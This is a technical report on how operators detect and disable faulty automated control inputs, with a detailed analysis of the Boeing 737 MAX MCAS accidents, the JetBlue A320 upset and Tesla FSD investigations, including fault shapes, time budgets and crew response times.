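# Detecting and disabling faulty automated control inputs

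## How automation moves a control, and how that can go wrong

Automatic control means letting one machine operate another. A thermostat opens a heating valve, an autopilot moves the tail surfaces of an aircraft, and a driver-assistance system turns the steering rack of a car. The command or movement that reaches the valve, tail or rack is the control input. It usually suits the situation, and it is faulty when it does not, even if no component has broken. For example, an airliner's automatic brakes can come on during take-off without any part having failed. A person or monitoring software then has to recognise the faulty input and stop it while recovery is still possible.

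In this report, "AI-driven" covers everything from fixed control rules, which engineers write as logic and formulas (above this temperature, open the valve by that much), to learned controllers, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data. Many products combine the two, for instance by using a network to recognise lane markings and a hand-written rule to steer between them. Most of the accident evidence comes from fixed rules, including the best documented case, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In those crashes, a fixed rule known as MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down because of a wrong sensor reading. The lessons about sensors, switches and reaction times also apply to learned controllers, which move the same kinds of hardware. However, engineers can't inspect a neural network's rule as they can a fixed one, because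 the network has no written rule.

### From sensor to machine

Six links connect the outside world to a moving control: sensor, estimate, control rule, command, actuator and machine. An airliner's automatic brakes show how these links fit together. They are the worked example in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis.

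Switches in the landing gear close when the wheels take the aircraft's weight, and other sensors measure wheel speed. The brake computer uses these readings to estimate whether the aircraft has landed. The control rule turns the estimate into a decision, roughly "if landed, and if the crew has armed the system, brake". The computer then sends a command for a certain amount of braking, and the actuator, here the hydraulics, presses the brakes. As the aircraft slows, the sensors register the change in wheel speed, and the loop runs again.

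An error can enter at any link. The controller's estimate of the system's state is especially important because every later link can work correctly and still produce the wrong result. The handbook's examples are an estimate that an aircraft is descending when it is climbing, and one that a car is in Park when it is in Reverse. A late or missing sensor reading can have the same effect as a false one. Further along, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) distinguishes between a command that never arrives, a command that arrives but has no effect, and an actuator that fails. Because these failures can occur after a command is issued, a log of commands does not prove what the control did.

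People mostly see the two ends of this chain. Instruments show them some of the sensor readings, and they can feel or watch the machine move. Sometimes they can also see the control move, such as when a steering wheel turns or a valve indicator moves. They usually can't see the rule and the command in the middle, except for a light or a word on a display that shows the current mode.

An operator can interrupt the automation at several points. They can disarm the computer or throw a cutout, a switch that disconnects the automation from the actuator. They can also override the automation by pushing back on the control, which overpowers it but leaves it switched on. An interruption only helps against faults upstream of it. For example, a cutout stops a bad command whatever produced it, but it cannot free a jammed actuator.

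In the handbook's example, the crew must monitor the braking, disable the brake computer if it malfunctions, and brake by hand. Leveson and Thomas draw the obvious conclusion that the crew needs a sensor reading or warning that reveals the malfunction. Designers can still miss this requirement, and without such a signal the crew has no reason to switch the computer off.

### Three origins of a faulty control input

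The first cause is a wrong sensor reading fed to a correct rule. MCAS is the famous example. Another involved Airbus A320-family aircraft, for which the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered new flight control computer software in 2019 after reports that several angle-of-attack probes, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had become blocked (FAA, 2019). In this kind of fault, the computer typically does what its designers intended for the reading it receives, so a test of the computer alone will find nothing wrong.

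A second source of faulty inputs is a corrupted computation or an actuator that does not follow its commands. The most likely recent example is a JetBlue Airbus A320 that pitched nose-down in cruise on 30 October 2025 without a command from its crew. The movement lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau, BEA. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people were hurt.

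The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer, which drives the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, still lists a malfunction of that computer as only a "possible contributing factor". According to the directive, the same condition could, at worst, move the elevator hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

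Sources disagree about what upset the computer. Airbus pointed to intense solar radiation, which it said could corrupt flight control data, and warned that about 6,000 jets might need a fix, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). SIDC's *Single event upset*, from a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, counters that no solar proton storm was under way in late October. It reports that most specialists think it more likely that a cosmic ray, a single particle, struck the memory and flipped bits. The difference hardly matters to an operator, and a designer can learn more from the fix. Regulators had airlines replace the L104 version of the computer with the L103+ version, which FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates takes three hours of labour per aircraft. Particles strike every version, so if changing the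 version is enough, the computer's design probably determined whether a flipped bit could affect the elevator.

The third origin is a learned controller that errs even though every component works. In a car, for example, the cameras, processor and steering can all work correctly while the neural network's output is wrong for that road. Controllers with fixed rules can also fail this way. Training slides hosted by IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, show a chemical plant whose computer opens the catalyst valve while the water valve is shut. An engineer who finds that mistake can add the missing condition to the program. In a neural network, the mistake is spread across many numerical weights, and retraining to remove it may change the network's behaviour in other situations.

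Documented accidents of this third kind are hard to find. The closest candidates come from an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision. NHTSA's request for information to Tesla lists complaints and reports of cars that drove into intersections against a red light, entered opposing lanes, or went straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA says in its opening notice that the behaviour seems to occur most often at intersections, but that the investigation will cover any other situation where it may arise, such as driving beside a lane of opposing traffic or approaching a railway crossing.

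These are allegations under investigation. They do not establish that the sensors and computers were sound, as a case of the third kind would require, and outsiders can check very little. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for a related inquiry consisted of redacted text or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, encountered the same redactions in November 2026. That a system was reportedly engaged in a fatal crash does not show that it caused the crash.

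### The shapes a fault takes over time

Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe commands into four classes: a command that is missing when needed; one that is present when it should not be; one that comes too early, too late or out of order; and one that stops too soon or lasts too long. They consider the list provably complete, counting commands of the wrong size or direction in the second class. The list is useful for design, but an operator sees a fault as a pattern over time. The same few patterns occur in aircraft, cars and process plants.

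| Shape | What the control does | What an operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway | Keeps moving towards the end of its travel | A wheel, lever or position indicator that does not stop, and a growing effort to hold the machine steady |
| Stuck | Holds one position while the situation changes | An indicator that stays put while, say, a tank goes on filling |
| Slow drift | Creeps away from the right position | Nothing striking at any one moment; a widening gap against a second instrument or a landmark |
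| Oscillation | Swings to and fro around the right position | Weaving, pitching or surging in a rhythm, which badly timed corrections can make worse |
| Repeated pulses | Moves, stops, then moves again | Separate episodes with calm in between, each calling for the same correction |
| Missing command | Stays still when it should move | No event at all, which only somebody expecting one will notice |

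Runaway is the easiest of these to picture and the one pilots have long had a drill for. It can have more than one cause on the same aircraft. In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA found that, besides MCAS, an extremely remote computer failure could also make the horizontal tail run away, which would require a prompt response from the pilots (FAA, 2020).

Pulses are more deceptive because each pause looks like a recovery. MCAS produced them because, while the wrong reading lasted, it could command nose-down again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch. The JetBlue event was a single brief pulse. Stuck controls and missing commands look alike to the operator but need different remedies. If only the command is missing, the actuator still works, so the operator can usually move the control another way, but that may be impossible if the actuator has seized.

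### Authority and the time budget

How much harm any of these shapes can do depends on the automation's authority, meaning how far, how fast and how often it can move the control. Distance, speed and frequency need separate limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest kind of limit, a clamp. For a command *u* with a permitted range from −1 to 1, the clamp passes on max(−1, min(1, *u*)), so a command of 5 comes out as 1. This bounds the size of each command but not their total. If each command moves the control from where the last one left it, a series of modest movements can still take it all the way to its stop.

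Authority also sets the pace at which trouble develops, and so the time that remains to deal with it. A fault is survivable if

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time to the point of no recovery*

with the clock starting when the fault starts. The right-hand side is the time budget. The response time on the left runs from the operator's action until the correction takes hold, for example while brake pressure builds. The point of no recovery is the last moment at which a correction, once it has taken hold, can still prevent the loss.

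The point of no recovery comes before anything visible has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but no brake can stop it in time. They write *C*<sub>A</sub> for all the states that satisfy the rule at this instant and *C*<sub>S</sub> for the smaller set of states from which the controller can keep satisfying it indefinitely. The machine can no longer recover once it leaves *C*<sub>S</sub>, even if it is still well inside *C*<sub>A</sub>. The size of *C*<sub>S</sub> depends on what the controller and actuators can do, so stronger brakes move the point of no recovery closer to the wall.

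An invented example illustrates the inequality. A lane-keeping system begins to steer a car gently towards the next lane, where a lorry is driving alongside. The car moves sideways at 0.3 metres per second and has 0.9 metres to spare. Firm counter-steering stops the sideways movement within about 5 centimetres once it takes effect, so it must take effect within 2.85 seconds. The driver needs 1.2 seconds to notice the problem, 0.5 to decide what to do and 0.3 to turn the wheel, and the car takes 0.2 to respond. The total is 2.2 seconds, so the car avoids the lorry. If the driver had spent one more second looking at the dashboard, the response would have come too late. If the system steers harder and the car moves sideways at 0.6 metres per second, the time available falls to 1.2 seconds, and even an attentive driver needs all of that to notice the problem.

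Doubling the speed more than halved the time budget, because a faster drift also takes more room to stop. A slower drift lengthens the budget but is not necessarily safer, because the time to detect it may increase by just as much. A drift too slow to notice can use up a budget of several minutes.

Regulators reason in much the same way, though without symbols. In its traffic-violation inquiry, NHTSA asks whether some unexpected manoeuvres within FSD's authority "forestall the driver's supervision", as quoted on the Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* page. In other words, it asks whether the car could finish the manoeuvre before the driver could step in. In a separate inquiry into fog, glare and other conditions of poor visibility, since upgraded to an engineering analysis, NHTSA asks whether the system alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond", as quoted in Strong's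 *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*. The FAA went further with the 737 MAX. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out a procedure.

### Where the operator stands

The left-hand side of the inequality depends heavily on what the person was doing when the fault began. An operator who steers alongside the automation, such as a driver with hands on the wheel and lane-keeping on, feels a wrong movement directly and can override it at once. The handbook describes this arrangement as two controllers in parallel. It says the arrangement is fast but warns that each party may assume the other is dealing with the problem. An operator who keeps correcting a small error by feel may also prevent anyone, including themselves, from noticing it.

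A supervising operator sets the goal, watches the result and steps in when necessary. Responsibilities are clearer, but according to the handbook, reactions are slower and the supervisor relies on the automation to pass on commands. Designers therefore often add a bypass, such as brake pedals that let pilots apply the brakes directly when the brake computer malfunctions. Supervising does not reduce the operator's legal responsibility. NHTSA holds the driver of a car under FSD fully responsible at all times.

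A remote operator's commands pass through a longer chain. For an unmanned aircraft, Leveson and Thomas trace a command from a button on a console through an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite to a receiver on board. Sensor readings are delayed on the way down and commands are delayed on the way up, and the operator can't feel the machine move. If a link breaks, the operator can lose control entirely.

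Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in which detecting a problem was of little use without a way to correct it. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed an order to recover at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000. At the average speed of the dive, about four seconds separated the first call from the last. The instructor saw the problem and decided what to do in time, but he could act only by radio, and the student could not hear him. An automatic system on board, an early form of runtime assurance, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

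## The Boeing 737 MAX: three flights with a wrong sensor reading

In October 2018 and March 2019, an automatic flight-control system called MCAS moved the tail the wrong way on three Boeing 737 MAX flights. The first crew landed safely. The other two flights, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, crashed within twelve minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board. Each time, the left angle-of-attack sensor read far too high and MCAS responded as Boeing had designed it to. The three crews therefore faced much the same fault, and their responses can be compared.

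### Why Boeing added MCAS, and how it worked

The 737 MAX is a derivative of the older 737-800, with new engines that have a larger fan and a redesigned housing. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing found during preliminary design that the new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. This was undesirable because too large an angle stalls the wing. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS to push the nose back down. It first intended MCAS for medium speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

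MCAS worked through the stabilizer trim. The stabilizer is the main part of an airliner's horizontal tail, and an electric motor tilts it slowly to remove the steady force that the pilot would otherwise have to hold on the control column. Pilots run the motor with thumb switches on the control wheel. The stabilizer's position is measured in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17 (fully nose-up). The column moves the elevator, a hinged panel along the tail's rear edge, for quick changes of pitch. If the stabilizer is far from the position that suits the flight, the pilot has to pull or push hard on the column to compensate.

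The original rule worked like this:

1. MCAS operated only in manual flight, with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted.
2. It used the reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the reading exceeded a threshold, which varied with the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, MCAS trimmed nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the tail back to where it had been.
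4. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the thumb switches. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again.

A full activation therefore takes 2.5 degrees ÷ 0.27 degrees per second, or about 9 seconds. This matches the recorded inputs, the first of which lasted 10 seconds on both Lion Air flights and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian flight, where it moved the tail from 4.6 units to 2.1, a change of 2.5 degrees.

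The 2.5-degree limit applied to each MCAS activation, not to the total. From a take-off setting of 5.6 units, two full activations separated by only a brief press of the thumb switch would leave the stabilizer at about 0.6 units, almost at its stop. If the sensor reading stayed high and the pilot never touched the trim switches, MCAS would activate only once. If the pilot trimmed briefly against it, the system reset and could move the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees five seconds later.

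MCAS also trimmed faster than the pilots could with their switches. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, notes that MCAS ran the trim motor at the rate meant for flight with the flaps extended, even though the flaps were up. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain had to trim for nine seconds to undo about seven seconds of MCAS trim. Engineers could have worked all of this out in advance from the written rule, whereas they would have to test a learned controller to discover such a pattern.

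### The crew that landed

The trouble on the Lion Air aircraft began on 26 October 2018, when warning flags appeared on the captain's speed and altitude displays. Two days later, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error, according to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT).

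On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of an approaching stall, went off as the nose came up for take-off and did not stop until the end of the flight. The captain's instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed nose-up to counter it, and MCAS trimmed nose-down again. After several rounds, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

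NTSB reports that the captain then moved the two cutout switches, which on this aircraft disconnect the thumb switches as well as the automation. When he restored the connection, the fault returned almost immediately, and he used the cutout switches again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Restoring the connection showed that the fault was still there and that the cutout had stopped it. It also exposed the aircraft to another nose-down movement, a risk that depends on how far out of trim the tail already is.

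Indonesia's investigators found that this crew had been briefed on the aircraft's faults. The pilots therefore had reason to distrust the aircraft before they took off, although they knew nothing of MCAS, which neither the flight manual nor their training covered. The FAA had initially taken the flight as evidence that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could cope. The NTSB also counts these pilots among the crews whose responses did not match Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The flight shows that the cutout worked and that a crew could find it, but one success by a forewarned crew is poor evidence of how often other crews would do the same.

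After landing, the crew reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the control feel system, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout. KNKT says the alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors was not available on this aircraft, so the crew could not report it. Only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have fixed the fault, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

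### Lion Air 610: control without a cure

Lion Air 610 left Jakarta on 29 October with 189 people on board. The pilots did not discuss the previous flight's problems in their recorded briefing. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, the two pilots' instruments disagreed, and the first officer asked a controller what altitude the radar showed. Once the flaps had fully retracted, MCAS trimmed the tail nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8.

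Before that movement had finished, the captain called for the flaps again. They stayed extended for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not operate. Extending the flaps was a second way to stop MCAS, but nothing in KNKT's account suggests that the crew knew this. The crew retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS activated as soon as the flaps were fully up.

It then acted more than 20 times in about six minutes. KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations before the captain gave up the controls. These applied about a minute and a half of nose-down trim in total, and the crew, mostly the captain, countered with about two minutes of nose-up trim. During this period, the recorded tail position stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units and the aircraft held roughly 5,000 feet. The captain kept correcting the trim but did not stop the system from activating again.

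The first officer, meanwhile, spent more than a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it aloud while answering several heading instructions from controllers. KNKT concludes that the crew did not identify the runaway stabilizer. It considers that the many alerts, the repeated activations and the radio traffic made the aircraft harder to control.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline of the handover includes no mention of the trimming the captain had been doing. Six seconds after the first officer confirmed that he had control, the next activation moved the tail trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units.

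| Seconds after the first officer took control | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Tail position recorded | Force on his column | His nose-up trim in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | not listed | 1 second |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds | 1 second, then 4 more |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |
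| 59 | until the recording ended | not listed | not listed | none |

Excluding the final second, MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds in this period and the first officer for 10. Only the amount of correction had changed; the sensor error and the rule were the same as before. The last two activations each began five seconds after the first officer released the switch, as the reset required. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to a controller about altitude, answered that it was okay. The aircraft had stayed up through about five and a half minutes of repeated activations under steady correction, but the correction was no longer steady after the handover, and the flight ended about a minute later.

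### Ethiopian Airlines 302: the cutout came with the tail out of trim

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading rose to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right one peaked at 15.3 degrees. The stick shaker started, and the captain's speed and altitude displays began reading too low.

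The bad reading also affected the autopilot. EAIB recounts that the captain engaged it on his third attempt. A computer had used the false angle of attack to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the speed on the captain's display, and the autopilot lowered the nose to reach that minimum. The aircraft began to descend, and the autopilot disconnected 32 seconds after it was engaged. Four seconds later the flaps finished retracting, so both conditions for MCAS to activate were met: the autopilot was off and the flaps were up.

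The first activation left the tail at 2.1 units, and the captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which moved the tail back by 0.2 units. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. He trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, which cut the activation short and returned the tail to 2.3 units. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout, and the captain agreed. They most likely operated it about 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the tail.

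The cutout worked as intended. When the computer commanded a third nose-down movement a few seconds later, the tail did not move. But the cutout also left the tail at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS began, and disabled the thumb switches, which were the pilots' quickest way of trimming back.

For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots held the aircraft up by pulling on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did. With the engines still near take-off thrust, the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots and settled between 360 and 375. The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not, tried to move it by hand, and reported within seconds that this did not work either. Even so, the aircraft had climbed to about 6,200 feet above the airfield when the captain, straining,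 said that the pitch was not enough.

He then said "put them up", and the cockpit microphone picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches. The flight recorder then registered two brief presses of the thumb switches, which it could do only if both cutout switches were back in their normal position. The presses left the tail at about 2.3 units and started another five-second countdown, after which MCAS trimmed nose-down for about five seconds and took the tail to 1.0.

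Holding the trim switch longer might have changed the outcome. Earlier in the flight, the captain had trimmed at about 0.2 degrees a second. At that rate, returning the tail to 4.6 units would have taken around 11 seconds of steady pressure, if the motor could still move the tail as quickly at the much higher speed. Under the original logic, MCAS could not have moved the tail while he held the switch.

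As the nose-down trim took effect, the aircraft went from half a degree nose-up to almost 8 degrees nose-down in 3.5 seconds. The crew then pulled with a maximum force of 110 pounds according to EAIB's summary, or 180 pounds according to its detailed history, but this did not stop the dive. The recording ended 23 seconds after the last activation began, with the aircraft at 500 knots.

### The dispute over the cause

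Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. They gave the probable cause, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS and "its unrecoverable activation system". AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes the report as blaming only Boeing.

The American NTSB and the French BEA, which had taken part in the inquiry, objected publicly. Neither agency denied that MCAS had contributed to the crash, but both faulted the crew's handling of trim and thrust. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB contested the word "unrecoverable" and wanted the probable cause to include that "appropriate crew management of the event", following the procedures of the time, would have saved the aircraft. BEA (2023) said that its comments mainly concerned the period between the loss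 of the sensor's vane and the first MCAS activation, when the captain was trying to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was active. The agency thought that analysing this period could yield lessons beyond MCAS.

The agencies also disagree about what broke the sensor. The NTSB thinks a bird probably struck it and tore off the vane, while Ethiopia's EAIB considers the sensor defective. EAIB lists electrical and flight control faults on the aircraft going back to December 2018 and correctly says that a bird strike can't explain any of them, but those faults don't rule out a bird strike on the day of the crash. The cause made no difference to the crew, since MCAS would have acted on the same false reading either way.

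The flight data strongly support the criticism that the captain trimmed too little. The tail never got back above 2.3 units after the first activation, and he applied nose-up trim for a total of about 11 seconds before the cutout. It is less clear why he stopped. EAIB notes that his longer correction ended after the ground warnings had disappeared, and he may have taken the silence to mean that he had trimmed enough.

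The engines stayed at about 94 per cent of their reference fan speed for most of the flight, and the Ethiopian inquiry found that the levers remained at take-off thrust. The high thrust mattered because a badly trimmed tail is harder to counteract at higher speed. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, opposing MCAS became increasingly difficult and eventually impossible.

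The bad sensor also contributed to the thrust problem. Once the left and right airspeeds diverged, the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The crew got no alert about this, and the only sign was a display that stayed on "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". However, the overspeed alarm clearly warned them of the result. It sounded for more than two minutes, and both pilots mentioned the speed.

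The flight recorders had no channel for MCAS or the cutout switches, so investigators inferred the state of both from the pattern of commands and tail movements. That inference is strong, because a nose-down command with no tail movement has few other plausible explanations. The evidence on hand trimming is much weaker. A click, a few words and the fact that the tail did not move are not enough to establish whether the wheel was too heavy to turn or the first officer gave up too soon.

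Whether the Ethiopian crew could have recovered depends on the point in the flight. During the first two activations the electric trim still worked, and the captain of Lion Air 610 had used it to keep control through 21 activations. The NTSB therefore has the stronger argument that MCAS was not in itself unrecoverable. By the last activation, the Ethiopian crew had a tail far out of trim, very high speed and 23 seconds left, and that dive may well have been unrecoverable. For the minutes in between, the answer depends on how heavy the hand wheel was at that speed, which only tests on the ground can measure, and on how much can be expected of pilots facing several alerts at once. The NTSB itself had observed in 2019 that the alerts and indications did not lead the accident crews to begin the runaway procedure when MCAS first acted.

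## How operators notice a wrong input, and how long they take

According to the NTSB, Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted movement of the 737 MAX's tail from any of three cues: the trim wheel turning, the aircraft's path changing or the control column feeling heavier. All of these cues were present on the three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, and each crew was soon pulling against the movement. Two crews took far longer to work out that something was repeatedly trimming the tail, and the third never did.

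### The cues, and how operators lose them

The most direct cue is the sight or sound of a control moving when nobody has touched it. The 737 has a trim wheel on each side of the pedestal between the pilots, and both wheels spin audibly when the horizontal stabilizer moves. KNKT thinks the rattle of the stick shaker may have drowned out that sound on Lion Air 610.

Pilots can miss a trim movement entirely. In a simulator experiment reported in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), the pitch trim moved to 48 per cent of its maximum nose-up setting within three seconds. None of the 20 airline pilots noticed, according to their answers afterwards. The simulator's trim wheels were silent and the aircraft was losing speed quickly at the time, so the result doesn't show whether the usual noise would have alerted them.

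Some machines lack this cue by design. On many airliners with electronic flight controls, the sidestick stays still while the autopilot moves the control surfaces. A car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels can turn one without the other. In a process plant, the operator may see only an indicator on a screen, and some indicators show the commanded valve position, which may differ from the actual one.

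A force felt in the hand can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere. KNKT concludes that the Lion Air pilots reacted to the growing force on the column and not to MCAS itself. But the force builds up only as the tail moves, so pilots feel it late. They can tell from it which way to correct, but not what is causing it. On both Lion Air flights, a warning light came on for the system that gives the column its artificial resistance, and a pilot could reasonably have blamed that system for the heavy column.

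An operator whose hands are off the control feels no force from it and needs time to reach it. In the lane-keeping example from the first section, the driver had 0.65 seconds to spare, so a driver with both hands in their lap would have to find the wheel within that time. Holding the control doesn't always help the operator notice a wrong input, since a joystick with a simple centring spring feels the same whatever the machinery is doing.

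An operator who has seen and felt nothing can still notice the fault from a change in the machine's path, but the path changes only after the control has moved and the machine has responded, so some of the available time has already passed. KNKT recounts that on the flight from Denpasar, a first officer travelling in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving just as the captain looked down to reach for the handbook. The first officer at the controls then said that the column was heavy.

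Skilful correction can hide a fault by preventing the change of path that would reveal it. The captain of Lion Air 610 held his altitude so well by trimming that his first officer, who was reading a checklist, had little reason to look up. An autopilot can also hide a fault by steadily correcting for it.

An alert can reach even an inattentive operator, but only if someone has designed one for the fault. Researchers call an automation failure without an alert a silent failure. MCAS had no alert of its own. The bad sensor reading set off the warnings on the three flights, and none of them were about the tail.

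The most informative cue is a mismatch between what the operator commanded and what the machine did. The captain of the Denpasar flight noticed that the tail began to trim nose-down by itself a few seconds after his first officer stopped trimming nose-up. This was informative because a gust or a clumsy correction can make an aircraft descend but does not turn the trim wheel. To use this cue, an operator has to know what the command was or, if the automation is steering, compare the movement with what the automation is meant to do. The Lion Air pilots could not make that comparison for a function their manuals left out.

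### From noticing to acting

An operator has to notice that something is wrong, identify its source, choose an action and carry it out. In the first section's inequality, the time to decide covers identifying the source and choosing the action. On the Denpasar flight, identifying the source took most of the time.

KNKT says this crew took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and use the cutout, and counts 12 MCAS activations before they did. It doesn't say when that interval began. It probably began at the first activation, because 12 activations in 220 seconds is one every 18 seconds, close to the rate on Lion Air 610. The crew used the cutout at 14:28:08, according to the flight recorder, so the first activation would have been at about 14:24:28.

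At 14:25:46, about 78 seconds later, the captain made an urgency call, citing instrument failure. According to KNKT, the crew had already heard the warning about the dive and discussed the heavy column. Their diagnosis was correct about the instruments but did not lead them to the trim. The captain moved the cutout switches 2 minutes and 22 seconds after the call.

Even then he misidentified the source, writing in his safety report after the flight that the speed trim system, a related function that also moves the tail, had been running in the wrong direction. The mistake did no harm during the flight because the cutout stops any electric trim command, and an operator needs to identify the source only well enough to pick the right switch.

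The crews had good reasons to correct the symptom before looking for the cause. According to KNKT's summary of Boeing's training manual, pilots should keep control of the aircraft before they analyse the problem. Pilots also trim away a heavy column on every flight, so they do it by habit and don't need to know what went wrong. If trimming works, it removes the force that prompted it, which leaves the crew with one less reason to keep looking for the cause.

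The pilots instinctively pulled back on the column. On a 737, this usually interrupts electric nose-down trim, which stops many trim faults at their source. Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was operating, so pulling back did not stop the faulty trim commands.

Landman and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the slow diagnosis. People interpret what they see through a "frame", a set of linked knowledge and expectations about the current situation. When a surprising event doesn't fit the frame, they have to find a new one before the right procedure comes to mind. That takes deliberate reasoning, which stress impairs, and someone in a hurry may settle on a frame that is also wrong. "Instrument failure" was such a frame for the Denpasar crew. It explained the conflicting speeds and altitudes but did not lead them to the remedy for the tail.

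### Assumed and observed times on the 737 MAX

Boeing followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds to a change in flight condition. According to KNKT, Boeing reasoned that pilots could first hold the aircraft with the column alone and then trim until the force was gone, and it regarded the cutout as available but not required. The three seconds were therefore an estimate of how quickly a pilot would begin to counter the movement, not of how long a crew would take to find the cause.

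The flights provide several different times to compare with this assumption. Each time in the table runs from the start of the automatic nose-down movement.

| Flight | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Denpasar to Jakarta | First pull on the column | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Denpasar to Jakarta | Cutout | about 3 minutes 40 seconds, assuming that KNKT's clock started at the first activation |
| Lion Air 610 | First pull on the column | less than 2 seconds |
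| Lion Air 610 | First nose-up trim | about 11 seconds |
| Lion Air 610 | Nose-up trim against each of the 21 activations before the handover | 1 to 6 seconds, median 4 |
| Lion Air 610 | Cutout | never |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | First nose-up trim | about 12 seconds |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Cutout | about 38 seconds |

KNKT says the captain made the first pull on the Denpasar flight, although its account suggests that the first officer was flying by then. The Ethiopian trim time combines two figures from the NTSB's early data, a nine-second MCAS movement and a gap of about three seconds before the captain trimmed against it.

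KNKT also reports a response time of eight seconds on Lion Air 610, for what it calls the second activation rather than for the captain's first use of trim. This fits poorly with the timeline in the same report, where the second automatic movement lasted eight seconds but the captain began trimming about six seconds into it. The flaps were also out by then, which should have prevented MCAS from operating, so another trim function may have been responsible. The eight-second figure is therefore weak evidence for any general claim about reaction times.

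The 21 later activations are better evidence because they form a series. The captain's delay averaged 3.9 seconds over the first seven, 3.7 over the next seven and 4.1 over the last seven. He got no faster with practice, even though the activations came about every 15 seconds. This fits KNKT's view that the pilots were responding to force, since the column took time to become heavy after each activation. A pilot who expected the next activation could have watched the trim wheel and reacted sooner.

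Boeing's assumption was therefore about right for the first pull on the column and off by only a second or so for most of the later trimming, but it was badly wrong for the first use of trim. MCAS shifts the tail by 0.81 degrees in the three seconds Boeing assumed. Its first movement on Lion Air 610 shifted the tail by 2.3 degrees, so the captain had nearly three times as much to undo.

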